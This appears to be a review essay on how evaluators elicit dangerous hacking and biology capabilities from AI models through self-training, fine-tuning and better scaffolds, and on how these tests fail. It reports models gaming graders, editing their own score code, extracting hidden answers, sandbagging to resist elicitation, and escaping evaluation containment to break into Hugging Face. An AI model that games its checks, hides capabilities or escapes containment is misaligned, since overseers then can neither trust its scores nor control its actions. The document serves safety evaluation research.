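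The experiment also used only one model, and the software around the model may matter as much as the training. Zhuo and colleagues tested a model of the same type and size, without self-training, in a different agent scaffold, and it solved 68.1 per cent of 91 InterCode tasks. That score is not directly comparable with Wei and colleagues' baseline because the task sets differ, but the ten-point gap between them is larger than any improvement visible in the self-training figures.

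The model also trained on only one batch of its own successes, whereas a full self-training loop would repeat the process. More attempts would probably have produced successes on harder development tasks. If the development tasks resembled the test tasks, the model would have solved about 44 of the 54 with ten attempts at each, compared with the 33 that contributed training data. Repeating the process might have helped further, as it did in Chaudhry's counting experiment. The result is therefore a poor guide to the most that self-training could achieve.

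The agent also had plenty of successes to learn from, because it solved about 60 per cent of the development tasks in one run. Wei and colleagues tested the untrained agent on two harder collections, where it solved an average of 6.5 out of 200 university-level tasks and 2.6 out of 40 professional-level tasks per run. They did not try self-training on either collection. A single run would have produced only a handful of examples, but evaluators are least likely to have good demonstrations for tasks this difficult.

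### What later studies add

Few researchers have trained agents in hacking environments. In February 2026, *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* still described this approach as "underexplored". The studies below report larger gains than Wei and colleagues found from self-training, but they also changed other parts of the method.

Zhuo and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 486 successful attempts, with at most two per exercise. Its score on InterCode CTF rose from 65.9 to 83.5 per cent, and its average across three collections rose from 22.0 to 31.9 per cent. But the successful attempts came from two other models, which had sometimes seen hints from published solutions. The 32-billion-parameter model itself could solve only 17.2 per cent of the 658 training exercises without hints, so it would have produced far fewer successes to train on.

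*Cyber-Zero* (2025) reports a similar shortage. The model producing its training data struggled to find flags without guidance, which greatly reduced the number of successful examples. Both studies show that training on successes can work well for hacking tasks, but they relied on outside help to collect enough successes.

*Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning on artificial cryptography exercises and tested on a separate public collection. The share of tasks it solved within eight attempts rose from 10 to 18 per cent. When training included hints or a planned sequence of tasks, the improvement carried over to new kinds of exercise.

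In the most detailed follow-up, *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to turn limited access to a Linux computer into full control. For each run, the software placed a new random secret in a file that only an administrator could read, so they could check success as reliably as with a flag. The test had 12 scenarios, with ten runs of each.

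Before fine-tuning, the model succeeded in 40.8 per cent of runs. Fine-tuning it on 2,000 successful examples from a stronger model raised this to 79.2 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 93.3 per cent. This last gain is strong evidence that a model can keep improving from its own attempts after training on good demonstrations. But every reinforcement-learning run started from the fine-tuned model, so the results do not show how much the original model could have improved on its own. It did succeed often enough to supply examples for self-training.

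Normann and colleagues left one family of weaknesses out of the training, and the final model succeeded in only two of ten runs on it. A larger model, with 31 billion parameters and none of this training, succeeded in all ten. They suggest that the smaller model lacked some of the necessary knowledge and that reinforcement learning mainly strengthened abilities it already had. Training for too long also made the model worse at new practice scenarios. With a pass/fail reward, its success rate on them peaked at 88 per cent and later fell to 83 per cent, while its success rate on the training scenarios stayed high.

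Prompt refinement has since worked on stronger models. In *SelfOp* (2026), a model used experience to improve its own instructions, without changing its weights or getting help from a stronger model. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce publicly known software flaws, this raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 38 to 55 per cent, above the larger GPT-5.4's initial 49 per cent. GPT-5.4 improved to 67.5 per cent. An evaluator who went straight to retraining would have missed this cheaper way to measure what these models could do.

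Current frontier models can solve most beginner exercises. In Zhuo and colleagues' 2025 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 86.8 per cent of the InterCode tasks. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in all 120 of Normann and colleagues' test runs, and GPT-6 Astra has found previously unknown browser flaws. Repeating Wei and colleagues' experiment on such models would require much harder tasks, because a model that solves nearly all the tasks at the start can't improve its score much.

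## Do developers and official testers train models this way before release?

Wei and colleagues gave their imagined attacker less than $36 of computing time. OpenAI has tested what a much better-funded attacker could do. In 2025 it released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. Before the release, it trained the larger one to be as good as possible at hacking and at biology that could help someone build a weapon. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which used reinforcement learning rather than the simpler loop of filtering and retraining.

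Most testing methods that developers and official testers publish rely on good prompts, tools, and a version of the model that doesn't refuse, which is less intensive than retraining the model on its own successes. In its main safety policy, OpenAI mentions fine-tuning as a step for models whose weights it plans to release.

### Training a model to be dangerous

Wallace and colleagues call their method *malicious fine-tuning*. Their imagined attacker has technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but cannot build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, the researchers further trained a near-final version of the 120-billion-parameter model with OpenAI's most effective in-house techniques.

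They first trained the model not to refuse, by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. With a little tuning, this brought the refusal rate on such requests close to zero without lowering the model's scores on general science questions.

For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use a web browser while it reasoned. The tasks included public sets of biology and chemistry questions, and internal ones on practical laboratory knowledge that people seldom write down. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the researchers made extra tasks of this kind. They had o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, insert errors into procedures from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them. Because they knew which errors o3 had inserted, they could grade the answers without an expert.

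For hacking, the model trained on 264 capture-the-flag exercises with a command line, standard security tools and a browser. The researchers blocked websites with published solutions and any page that contained the flag. They used a separate collection, Cybench, to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level exercises for the final test.

Some of the final biology tests needed a model to grade them. GPT-4o marked short answers about faulty procedures, and a model using detailed marking guides scored long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. These grades are less certain than those in a capture-the-flag hacking challenge, where the submitted flag either matches the correct one or doesn't.

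The training differed from a plain filter-and-retrain loop in both its starting point and its algorithm. OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, so Wallace and colleagues expected targeted improvements, not a dramatic change. Any ability that a loop could easily bring out might have been visible before they began.

### What the training added

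The model's scores rose substantially on many of the biology tests. The released version scored zero on the long-answer questions about biological threats because it refused them all. The trained version did better on them than the human experts, who scored about 20 per cent. But it fell short of experts at finding mistakes in procedures, despite the extra training tasks.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser. An evaluator could get much of that improvement by testing a version that doesn't refuse and giving it good tools, without training the model on dangerous tasks.

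OpenAI compared the trained gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse. The trained gpt-oss scored one point higher on a test of practical knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four further tests, which OpenAI ran with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It scored roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with a browser.

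The researchers also compared the trained gpt-oss with two more Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, on OpenAI's tests. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though often by a small margin. It led clearly on TroubleshootingBench, the test of unpublished laboratory procedures that OpenAI later gave to Astra, but gpt-oss already had a clear lead there before the extra training.

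These comparisons favour gpt-oss, because the researchers did not give the other open models the same malicious training. A rival that still scores higher is probably more capable, but if gpt-oss scores higher, the same training might have closed the gap. The comparisons are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how much the release added to what attackers could already download.

The trained model did slightly better on professional-level hacking exercises, but the difference was within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss scored higher than o3. The researchers also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, where an agent has to carry out a longer attack from start to finish. No model, including o3, completed any of these attacks without hints.

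Refusals could not explain the low scores, because the original gpt-oss never refused these tasks. The trained model also had a browser, but it did not try to use it in 74 per cent of its attempts and found something useful with it in only 4 per cent. Most failures came from more general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools or abandoning a promising approach too early.

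The researchers also tried several cheaper methods on the hacking exercises:

| Method | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on successes | Trained gpt-oss on successful attempts by an internal forerunner of o3 | No improvement |
| Fine-tuning on reworded successes | Had gpt-oss rewrite those attempts in its own words first | No improvement |
| Choosing each action | Had gpt-oss propose several next actions and pick the best | Small improvement |
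| Repeated attempts | Extrapolated from the success rates at smaller numbers of attempts | About 367 attempts to solve 75 per cent of the professional exercises |

Fine-tuning on successes comes closest to the self-training loop, but the successes were demonstrations from a different model. gpt-oss reworded them, which was meant to make them more like what it would write itself. The paper reports no experiment that trained gpt-oss on a filtered set of its own successes. The reinforcement-learning run is better evidence about self-training because the model did learn from its own attempts there, and the model gained little from that run.

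Zhuo and colleagues' model, by contrast, gained more than 17 points on easier exercises after training on other models' successes. It may have had more room to improve. If so, the benefit of extra training depends heavily on how much training the developer has already done, and evaluators who rely on results from lightly trained models will expect too much improvement from a frontier model.

The figure of 367 attempts comes from a formula that allows for attempts failing for the same reason:

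pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the success rate of a single attempt. The attempts are independent if α is 1, as in the simpler formula, and extra attempts help less as α gets smaller. With α = 0.5, for example, 100 attempts help only as much as 10 independent ones. Wallace and colleagues call the estimate naive, and it extends the curve well beyond their data. They think hundreds of attempts could be feasible for a well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws, but needing that many would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

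Wallace and colleagues say the small gain in hacking may underestimate gpt-oss's ability, for two reasons. Their training set was small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the software around the model was basic. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, improving such software helped more than self-training did.

Missing knowledge may also have limited gpt-oss, because OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of its initial training data. A determined attacker could try to put that data back. The researchers looked for an effect of the filtering by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar model that had seen about twice as much biology. The two did about equally well on biology, which suggests that restoring the data would bring no quick gains. But the researchers did not test this directly, and they still list restoring the data as a possible way to raise the scores.

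The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. OpenAI reasoned that even the maliciously trained version was, on the whole, weaker than o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of danger. In biology, "High" means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The researchers also judged that the release would add little to the risk from existing open models. They warned against relying on this second argument alone, because a series of releases that each add a little risk could together reach a dangerous level.

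The first argument has since become harder to repeat. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family, including Luna, the cheapest, as High in both hacking and biology, so an open-weight release of similar strength would need another justification.

### What developers promise to do

*When does capability elicitation bound risk* divides the usual methods into prompting a helpful-only model and fine-tuning a model on the particular dangerous task. Prompting is more convenient because the same helpful-only model can be used for many tests. Making a helpful-only model may also involve training, as it did for gpt-oss, but that training teaches the model to comply with requests, not how to hack.

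OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) mainly relies on the first method. OpenAI says it will test models at their most capable settings, with the best available scaffolds and almost no refusals, to approximate what the attacker it has in mind could get out of the model. It says the effort should depend on the access it expects people to have, and gives the example of "doing finetuning if the weights will be released".

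With that wording, OpenAI doesn't promise to train every model on dangerous tasks before launch. It also doesn't specify how much fine-tuning to do, or whether to use demonstrations or reinforcement learning. In an earlier version from 2023, OpenAI said more generally that fine-tuning "may better elicit model capabilities".

OpenAI acknowledges that any single round of elicitation gives "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". If OpenAI suspects a model is sandbagging, it plans either to use a method that overcomes the sandbagging or to assume a cautiously high score. The framework does not specify whether that method would be training.

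Under a footnote in the framework, models that OpenAI fine-tunes from one it has already judged to be below High ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to think that their capability has risen significantly. The hacking results for gpt-oss fit the assumption that fine-tuning does not ordinarily raise capability significantly. But Normann and colleagues more than doubled a small model's success rate at taking control of Linux computers, so the assumption seems safer for models that have already had a lot of similar training.

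OpenAI wrote its newer *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its section on accepting risk repeats the point about lower bounds and adds safety margins. For instance, OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. The section lists expert testing, expert consultations and in-depth evaluations by outside organisations as further evidence, but not task-specific training. These commitments may change again. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.

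Google is less specific about training. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says the company seeks to use "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" in its tests, but doesn't specify whether the augmentations include fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's 2025 research paper was clearer, naming fine-tuning as one way a bad actor might improve a model.

Google acknowledges in its policy that "other actors may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities" than it puts into its own assessments. It therefore sets conservative alert thresholds, meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. This margin can make up for the lack of such training only if it is larger than the improvement the training would bring, and Google would have to run the training at least occasionally to find that out.

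AI research is the exception. Google doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder than it does to use its models to speed up AI development, so it also uses its own progress as evidence. Its everyday work is in effect a strong attempt at elicitation. It has no similar incentive to get the most out of a model's ability to help build weapons.

Anthropic has used task-specific fine-tuning at least once, in its 2024 test of Claude 3, though Greenblatt and colleagues warned that demonstrations from an earlier Claude might not have brought out the model's full ability. That test is not evidence of how the company tests its current models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends safety measures for the whole industry at different levels of capability. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the trust that oversees it has been able to request an outside review of its risk reports and approve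 the reviewers. Such a review could examine whether Anthropic tried hard enough to bring out a model's abilities in the tests behind a report.

### What official testers do

The AI Security Institute's elicitation protocol lists five kinds of technique: better prompts, tools, choosing the best of several answers, agent scaffolds, and several copies of a model that criticise one another. It does not include fine-tuning. The institute defines elicitation as unlocking abilities after a model's training is complete, which suits a tester who receives a finished model from a company.

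The institute wants its experiments to reflect attackers with different levels of technical skill, expert knowledge and computing power. By that standard, a test should include training whenever the attacker could plausibly do it. The institute demonstrated the skills to run such tests in the 2025 sandbagging exercise, but companies don't always let outside testers train their models.

NAAIMES, an international network of government testing bodies, is also trying to standardise this work. Its good-practice guide for outside evaluators covers how to run elicitation experiments (NAAIMES, 2026). A shared guide should make results easier to compare, but testers will still depend on developers for access.

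That access has recently improved at OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, four outside organisations will receive some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including saved versions of models and training data. Their first projects mainly examine whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI's monitoring works, and none involves training a model to see how dangerous it could become. Still, an organisation with this access would be much better placed to do such training than one that can only send prompts.

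### Why the form of release matters

Once a developer has released a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can retrain it, and the developer cannot take it back. Testing only the released version therefore doesn't measure what the model could do after retraining. Wallace and colleagues point out that developers had often reported how reliably their open models refused harmful requests, even though people regularly publish "uncensored" versions of such models. Harmless training, for example in general cybersecurity, can also improve harmful skills.

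A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, and its users may have no way to train it. When they can't, a helpful-only model with good tools is closer to the worst case, because it resembles a model whose safety training a user has bypassed. But many companies let customers fine-tune hosted models. This gives attackers more options, though the developer can still inspect the training data and monitor how people use the fine-tuned model.

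A change in access can therefore make a test result out of date even if the model stays the same. OpenAI's framework lists enabling fine-tuning and releasing weights among the changes that can require a new assessment. In 2024, the AI Security Institute similarly recommended testing again when a fine-tuning service opens.

A thief who copies a hosted model's weights can train them freely, as anyone can with an open model. Google's framework gives this as a reason for protecting its models' weights. A developer that skips task-specific training when testing a hosted model is therefore relying partly on the weights staying secure. Sandbagging is another reason to train even a hosted model, since users could stumble on an ability that the model hid from testers.

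### The costs and hazards

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who could spend at least a million dollars, roughly 28,000 times the budget in Wei and colleagues' study. A large developer can afford either amount, but it would need a separate training run for each danger, each with its own tasks and grader. Assembling some of the biology tasks also took more expertise than a novice would have.

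Developers also have little time for this training just before a launch. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it was releasing models more often and needed automated tests that could keep pace, plus slower, deeper studies to check those tests. Training a model for a dangerous task fits better among the slower studies. A developer can start early on a near-final version, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but the scores then don't exactly match the final model's.

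If the training works, it produces a model more dangerous than the product, because it is better at harmful tasks and almost never refuses. OpenAI did not release the weights of its maliciously trained models and described the training only in outline. Theft of such a model is a greater hazard when the product is hosted than when its weights are public, because attackers could not otherwise make the hosted product's dangerous version, whereas with public weights they would mainly save the cost of training.

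The model may also cause harm during the test. In July 2026, OpenAI was running hacking evaluations on models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a model in training that used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet in September. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese news site IT之家. Anthropic reported in a post that August that it had paused its own higher-risk training environments. A loop that rewards successful attacks would strengthen the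 skills a model needs to escape, so running one requires secure containment.

OpenAI has since made such work more demanding. Over the summer, it began monitoring every frontier reinforcement-learning run and evaluation, which adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. When OpenAI replayed the July incident through the new system, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. For any research job that runs a model as an agent, researchers also need an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is acceptably safe. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that this requirement covers both reinforcement-learning experiments and evaluations.

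OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that the company should train frontier models without live internet access. This would make it harder to repeat the gpt-oss biology experiment on a frontier model, because the browser was one of the two main sources of improvement. Researchers would have to use a stored copy of part of the web, and if that copy left out useful pages, the test could underestimate what an attacker with live internet access could achieve.

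## When does the loop miss a capability that is there?

A self-training loop can leave a model's score unchanged even when the model has the ability the evaluator is looking for. The model may never have succeeded during sampling, which leaves nothing useful to train on, or the grader may have kept the wrong attempts. The score can also rise, then stall well below what the model could reach. Some remedies are easy to apply, but others require good examples, and an evaluator who already has those has little need for the loop.

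### Too few successes to start from

Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments suggest a realistic budget of 640 attempts a round for 50 rounds, or 32,000 in all. The table assumes that the success rate stays the same throughout the run.

| Success rate | Expected successes per round | Chance of any in a round | Expected successes in the run | Chance of any in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.4 | 99.8% | 320 | Almost 100% |
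| 0.01% | 0.064 | 6% | 3.2 | 96% |
| One in a million | 0.00064 | 0.06% | 0.032 | 3% |

At a 1 per cent success rate, only about six of the 64 attempts kept in each round are successes. The loop can probably still get started, because successes are ten times as common in the training data as in the model's attempts.

At a success rate of 0.01 per cent, the run will very likely contain a success, but the model may learn almost nothing from it, because only about three of the 3,200 training examples would be successes. An evaluator can avoid this by discarding every failure, saving the successes from all rounds and training on them repeatedly. One good demonstration was often enough to unlock a password-locked model, so three saved successes might be enough if the model already has the whole skill.

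Sun and colleagues tried a form of this on their Manufactoria puzzles. When a puzzle came up again, they included as many as three of the model's recent successes on it with the new attempts. The sudden jump in the success rate came earlier than with ordinary training, but the model then improved more slowly.

If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, there will probably be no successes to retrain it on. A 95 per cent chance of at least one success would take about three million attempts, more than 90 times the budget. The evaluator first has to make success more likely, most simply by adding easier tasks.

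Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Each puzzle described a map of ten paths, each ten points long, leading out from a central point, and the model had to write out the path to a named endpoint. It never succeeded, so it learned nothing from ordinary reinforcement learning. Three more sophisticated methods also failed. Two scored each step by trying several continuations and counting how many reached the right answer, which gives no information when every continuation fails.

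Mixing in an equal number of smaller maps, with five paths of five points, solved the problem without any change to the algorithm. A model trained only on the smaller maps could solve about 65 per cent of the large ones. Maps with only two paths were too easy to help, because the model learned to check two paths and then answer, which is useless on a map with ten. Training on a mixture of all the sizes worked, so an evaluator may not need to know in advance which easier tasks will help.

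The easier tasks also have to be the right kind. Sun and colleagues trained a model on one of two about equally difficult sets of intermediate puzzles before the target puzzles, which involved finding a sequence of colours on a tape. The model almost completely mastered the target puzzles after training on puzzles about matching colour patterns, but stayed stuck at a low score after training on puzzles that treated the colours as binary numbers.

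Training on easier problems helps less when the model can already solve some of the target problems. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a model solved 31.0 per cent of a set of logic puzzles before training, 41.2 per cent after training on easy and hard puzzles together, and 44.8 per cent when the easy ones came first. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) likewise reports only modest benefits from easier versions of programming problems. To test for hacking ability, an evaluator could start with exercises for high-school students and work up to professional ones, choosing easier exercises that involve the same kinds of security flaw as the hard ones.

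Partial credit is another way to start the loop. Suppose an attack has five steps and the model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The full attack works once in 100,000 attempts on average, so a run of 32,000 attempts has only a 27 per cent chance of including a success. But about six attempts in every round get through the first two steps, and giving credit for those steps provides attempts to train on.

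Greenblatt and colleagues found that partial credit made training slightly faster but did not change the overall results. Most of their models already succeeded sometimes, so this is weak evidence about a model that never does. With partial credit, Sun and colleagues' model began to solve puzzles it had never solved before. But on a harder set, its partial score rose a little and then stalled, and it solved none of the puzzles.

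The source of the partial credit also matters. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a model failed all eight attempts on 823 of 5,584 mathematics problems, or about 15 per cent. A second model judged individual steps, which can separate a nearly correct solution from a hopeless one. Across the full set of problems, training on this judge's marks worked as well as training with the answer key. On the hard problems it worked less well, unless the judge had a reference solution. An evaluator without good solutions would therefore get the least reliable partial credit on hard tasks, where it is most needed.

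A few imperfect demonstrations before the loop starts can also help, as they did in Greenblatt and colleagues' password experiments. If the demonstrations raise the success rate from one in a million to one in a thousand, the expected number of successes in the run rises from 0.03 to 32.

### A grader that passes the wrong attempts

The filter keeps the grader's mistakes along with the real successes, but random mistakes do less harm than one might expect. Let a be the share of correct attempts that the grader passes, and b the share of wrong ones. If the model succeeds with probability p, the odds that a kept attempt is correct are

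[p / (1 − p)] × (a / b)

Suppose the grader passes 90 per cent of correct attempts and 5 per cent of wrong ones, so that a/b is 18. A model with a 1 per cent success rate then produces training data that is 15 per cent correct. If the model learned to match this data exactly, the next round's data would be 77 per cent correct.

The data improves as long as a is larger than b. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same condition for reinforcement learning and shows that when b is larger, wrong answers spread until they dominate.

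*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a test of random grading errors on programming tasks. The model's best score was 0.892 when the grader misjudged 5 per cent of correct attempts and 5 per cent of wrong ones, and 0.869 when both rates were 30 per cent. Even when both rates were 50 per cent, which made the grader's marks random, the best score was 0.781, so the model could probably do much of the task before training.

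Grading errors are more damaging when the model can learn to trigger them. For example, honest attempts at a task might succeed 30 per cent of the time, while a trick that the model initially uses in 1 per cent of its attempts always fools the grader. Every trick attempt passes the filter but only 30 per cent of honest ones do, so each round multiplies the odds of the trick by 1/0.3. If the model matches the kept data each time and its honest attempts get no better, it will use the trick in 81 per cent of its attempts after five rounds. The measured success rate will have risen from 31 to 86 per cent, while the real one will have fallen from 30 to 6 per cent.

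The same pattern appears in real training. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of grader errors in *Checking the Checkers* (2026) and found that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors the model can exploit can make its real performance stall or collapse. In an experiment by Egashira and others, a model trained on arithmetic reached a pass@1 of 85.6 per cent with an accurate grader, but ended at 0.6 per cent with one that could be fooled by the word "python". The model may still have been able to do the arithmetic, but an ordinary test would no longer have shown it.

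In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) used expert iteration to train GPT-4o-mini on tasks where it could score highly only by gaming them. Early tasks rewarded flattery, and later ones rewarded altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. After each task, the researchers fine-tuned the model on its high-scoring attempts. The final task, used only for testing, let the model edit the code that calculated its score.

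The standard loop never led the model to edit its score, and two of the three runs stopped early because the model produced too few high-scoring attempts. The researchers then let the model see its score, reflect and try again while producing the training data, for up to five attempts in all. With this change, the trained model edited its score in two of three runs, though rarely. The experiment was small, and every training example involved gaming by design. It shows that the loop can teach a model to game its tasks, but not how often this would happen in an ordinary evaluation.

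Reflection also helped the model find gaming strategies without any training. GPT-4o-mini never used one of the checklist tricks in 10,000 independent attempts, but did so in 2 per cent of the runs that included reflection. Reflection could help an evaluator find rare genuine successes in the same way, if the grader is hard to fool.

Cheating can greatly change a measurement even without a training loop. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

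| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. It did not retrain the model in its experiment, but a self-training loop that counted the cheating as success would have trained the model to cheat more. In a hacking evaluation, breaking into the grader is evidence of some hacking ability, but it doesn't show that the model can attack the intended target, so the evaluator should record it separately.

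The simplest safeguard against cheating is to read the attempts before training on them. Wei and colleagues' hacking agent produced only 33 successes, few enough for a person to check. Even a little cheating in the data can matter. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models were trained on records of other attempts, 1.2 per cent of which contained cheating. During later reinforcement learning, two of the models began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed.

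Fixing the grader is better than catching its mistakes afterwards. In one study of tool-using agents, more secure graders cut the rate of cheating from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent without reducing genuine success. Evaluators should also score the final model with a separate, stricter grader. A large gap between the two scores would suggest that the model has learned to exploit flaws in the first grader, and that its real ability may be higher than the stricter score shows.

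A grader can also be too strict. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes that programs that check answers by fixed rules often reject correct ones, while models acting as judges more often pass wrong ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers recognised 86 to 93 per cent of correct answers in mathematics on average, but only 35 to 58 per cent on general science questions. When successes are rare, losing half of them could keep the loop from starting. A grader is especially likely to reject a correct solution that its designer did not expect.

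### Tasks with no cheap grader

Much of biology has no equivalent of the flag that confirms success in a hacking exercise. Testing whether a laboratory procedure works may take weeks, and an evaluator would not want to test dangerous procedures. In these cases, the loop needs a substitute for the real result.

One option is to use questions with known answers, which are easy to grade but measure knowledge better than practical skill. Multiple-choice questions also reward guessing. A model that knows 10 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will get 32.5 per cent right. About 70 per cent of its "successes" are then lucky guesses, and training on them teaches it nothing useful. OpenAI avoided guessing by having o3 insert errors into procedures for gpt-oss to find, but a model trained this way may learn to find o3's kinds of mistakes better than the kinds people make.

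Experts can grade more realistic answers, but they are slow. If each answer takes 15 minutes, one round of 640 takes 160 hours, and the full run of 32,000 takes 8,000 hours, or more than four years of one person's work. An expert who only reads a procedure may also approve one that sounds right but would fail in the laboratory, or reject an unfamiliar one that would work.

Models can mark thousands of answers quickly, but they make more mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report on a weak model grader that checked answers against lists of criteria. Measured against a panel of stronger models, it wrongly passed 10.3 per cent of cases in medicine and wrongly rejected 6.8 per cent. In science, it wrongly passed 19.8 per cent and wrongly rejected 4.4 per cent. The questions were ordinary ones, so error rates on dangerous biology could be quite different.

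If the science figures applied to whole answers, a model with a 2 per cent success rate would produce training data in which only about 9 per cent of the answers were correct. That is still an improvement on 2 per cent, but only if the errors are random. In one medical experiment, as the model trained against a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39 to 65 per cent. There was no such trend with a stronger judge. Even a perfect judge can apply only the criteria it has, and people who can't write a good answer may leave something important out of the criteria.

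Model graders seem to be least reliable on hard problems. One grader in the review, working without reference answers, rejected 0.6 per cent of correct solutions to the easiest quarter of problems and 49 per cent of correct solutions to the hardest quarter. Asking several models may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. By one estimate, the votes of nine leading models used as judges counted for only about as much as two independent votes.

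Another substitute is to have the model answer each question many times and treat its most common answer as correct. This fails for rare abilities, since an answer the model gives 2 per cent of the time will almost never be the most common one. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) tries to get around this by having the model write easier versions of a hard problem. The model keeps the ones it answers consistently and uses their worked solutions to help it learn the original. This works only if the model can write useful easier problems, and its consistent answers can still be wrong.

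Combining model graders with experts looks more promising. With the error rates from the science example and a 2 per cent success rate, a model grader would pass about 136 of 640 attempts, including 12 of the roughly 13 correct ones. Experts could then mark only those 136, which would take about 34 hours a round instead of 160. The saving would shrink if the model learned to fool the grader, and the grader might reject many correct answers on very hard tasks. Experts should therefore also check a sample of the rejected answers.

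### Losing variety too soon

A loop can stop too early even with a perfect grader and plenty of successes. Each round makes the model more likely to repeat approaches that have already worked, including on tasks where a different approach would work better. Wei and colleagues trained a hacking agent for ten epochs, and its approaches became less varied after just one round.

Starting with easier tasks can make the problem worse. Suppose a model uses approach A in 95 per cent of its attempts and approach B in the other 5 per cent. A solves 40 per cent of easy tasks and no hard ones, while B solves 20 per cent of easy tasks and 10 per cent of hard ones. If the evaluator trains only on easy tasks, A succeeds twice as often as B, so the odds of the model using B halve each round. After five rounds, B's share has dropped from 5 to 0.16 per cent, and the expected number of successes in 640 attempts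 at hard tasks has dropped from about 3 to 0.1.

Prakash and Buvanesh's model behaved much like this when it trained on maps with two paths and learned to check only two. Keeping some hard tasks in the mixture from the start might help, but it did not help their model, because the other tasks were too easy and the model never solved a hard one. Adding tasks of intermediate difficulty did help.

A model can lose the ability to solve some problems without its average score falling. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which models trained on marks they had generated themselves. Across three models, 21.6 per cent of problems went from solvable to unsolvable and 0.7 per cent went the other way, while pass@1 stayed flat or rose. A reliable outside grader should reduce this loss, but an evaluator who tracks only pass@1 could still miss it.

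Measuring pass@k on the validation tasks after each round would reveal the problem earlier. If pass@k falls, the evaluator can return to an earlier version of the model, collect some attempts from the original model, or limit how many similar solutions go into the training data. Keeping only one success per problem is not enough if the successes all use the same approach.

### A model that avoids succeeding

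The successes discussed so far were missing by chance, but a sandbagging model could also withhold them deliberately. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist reinforcement-learning elicitation. Fine-tuning on good examples restored the models' performance, though the paper notes that such examples may not be available in practice. The experiments did not use expert iteration, but it would presumably fail in the same way, because both methods need the model to produce successes before they can reinforce them.

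## What limit on risk can such a test support?

A loop that turns up no successes leaves the same record whether the model lacks the ability or is hiding it. Before anyone relies on that record to release a model, they have to decide what it rules out. Such a test can support three claims:

- The model can do at least this much.
- This procedure got no further.
- No realistic user will get further.

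A few genuine successes are enough to show that the model can do at least this much, and no later failure can overturn them.

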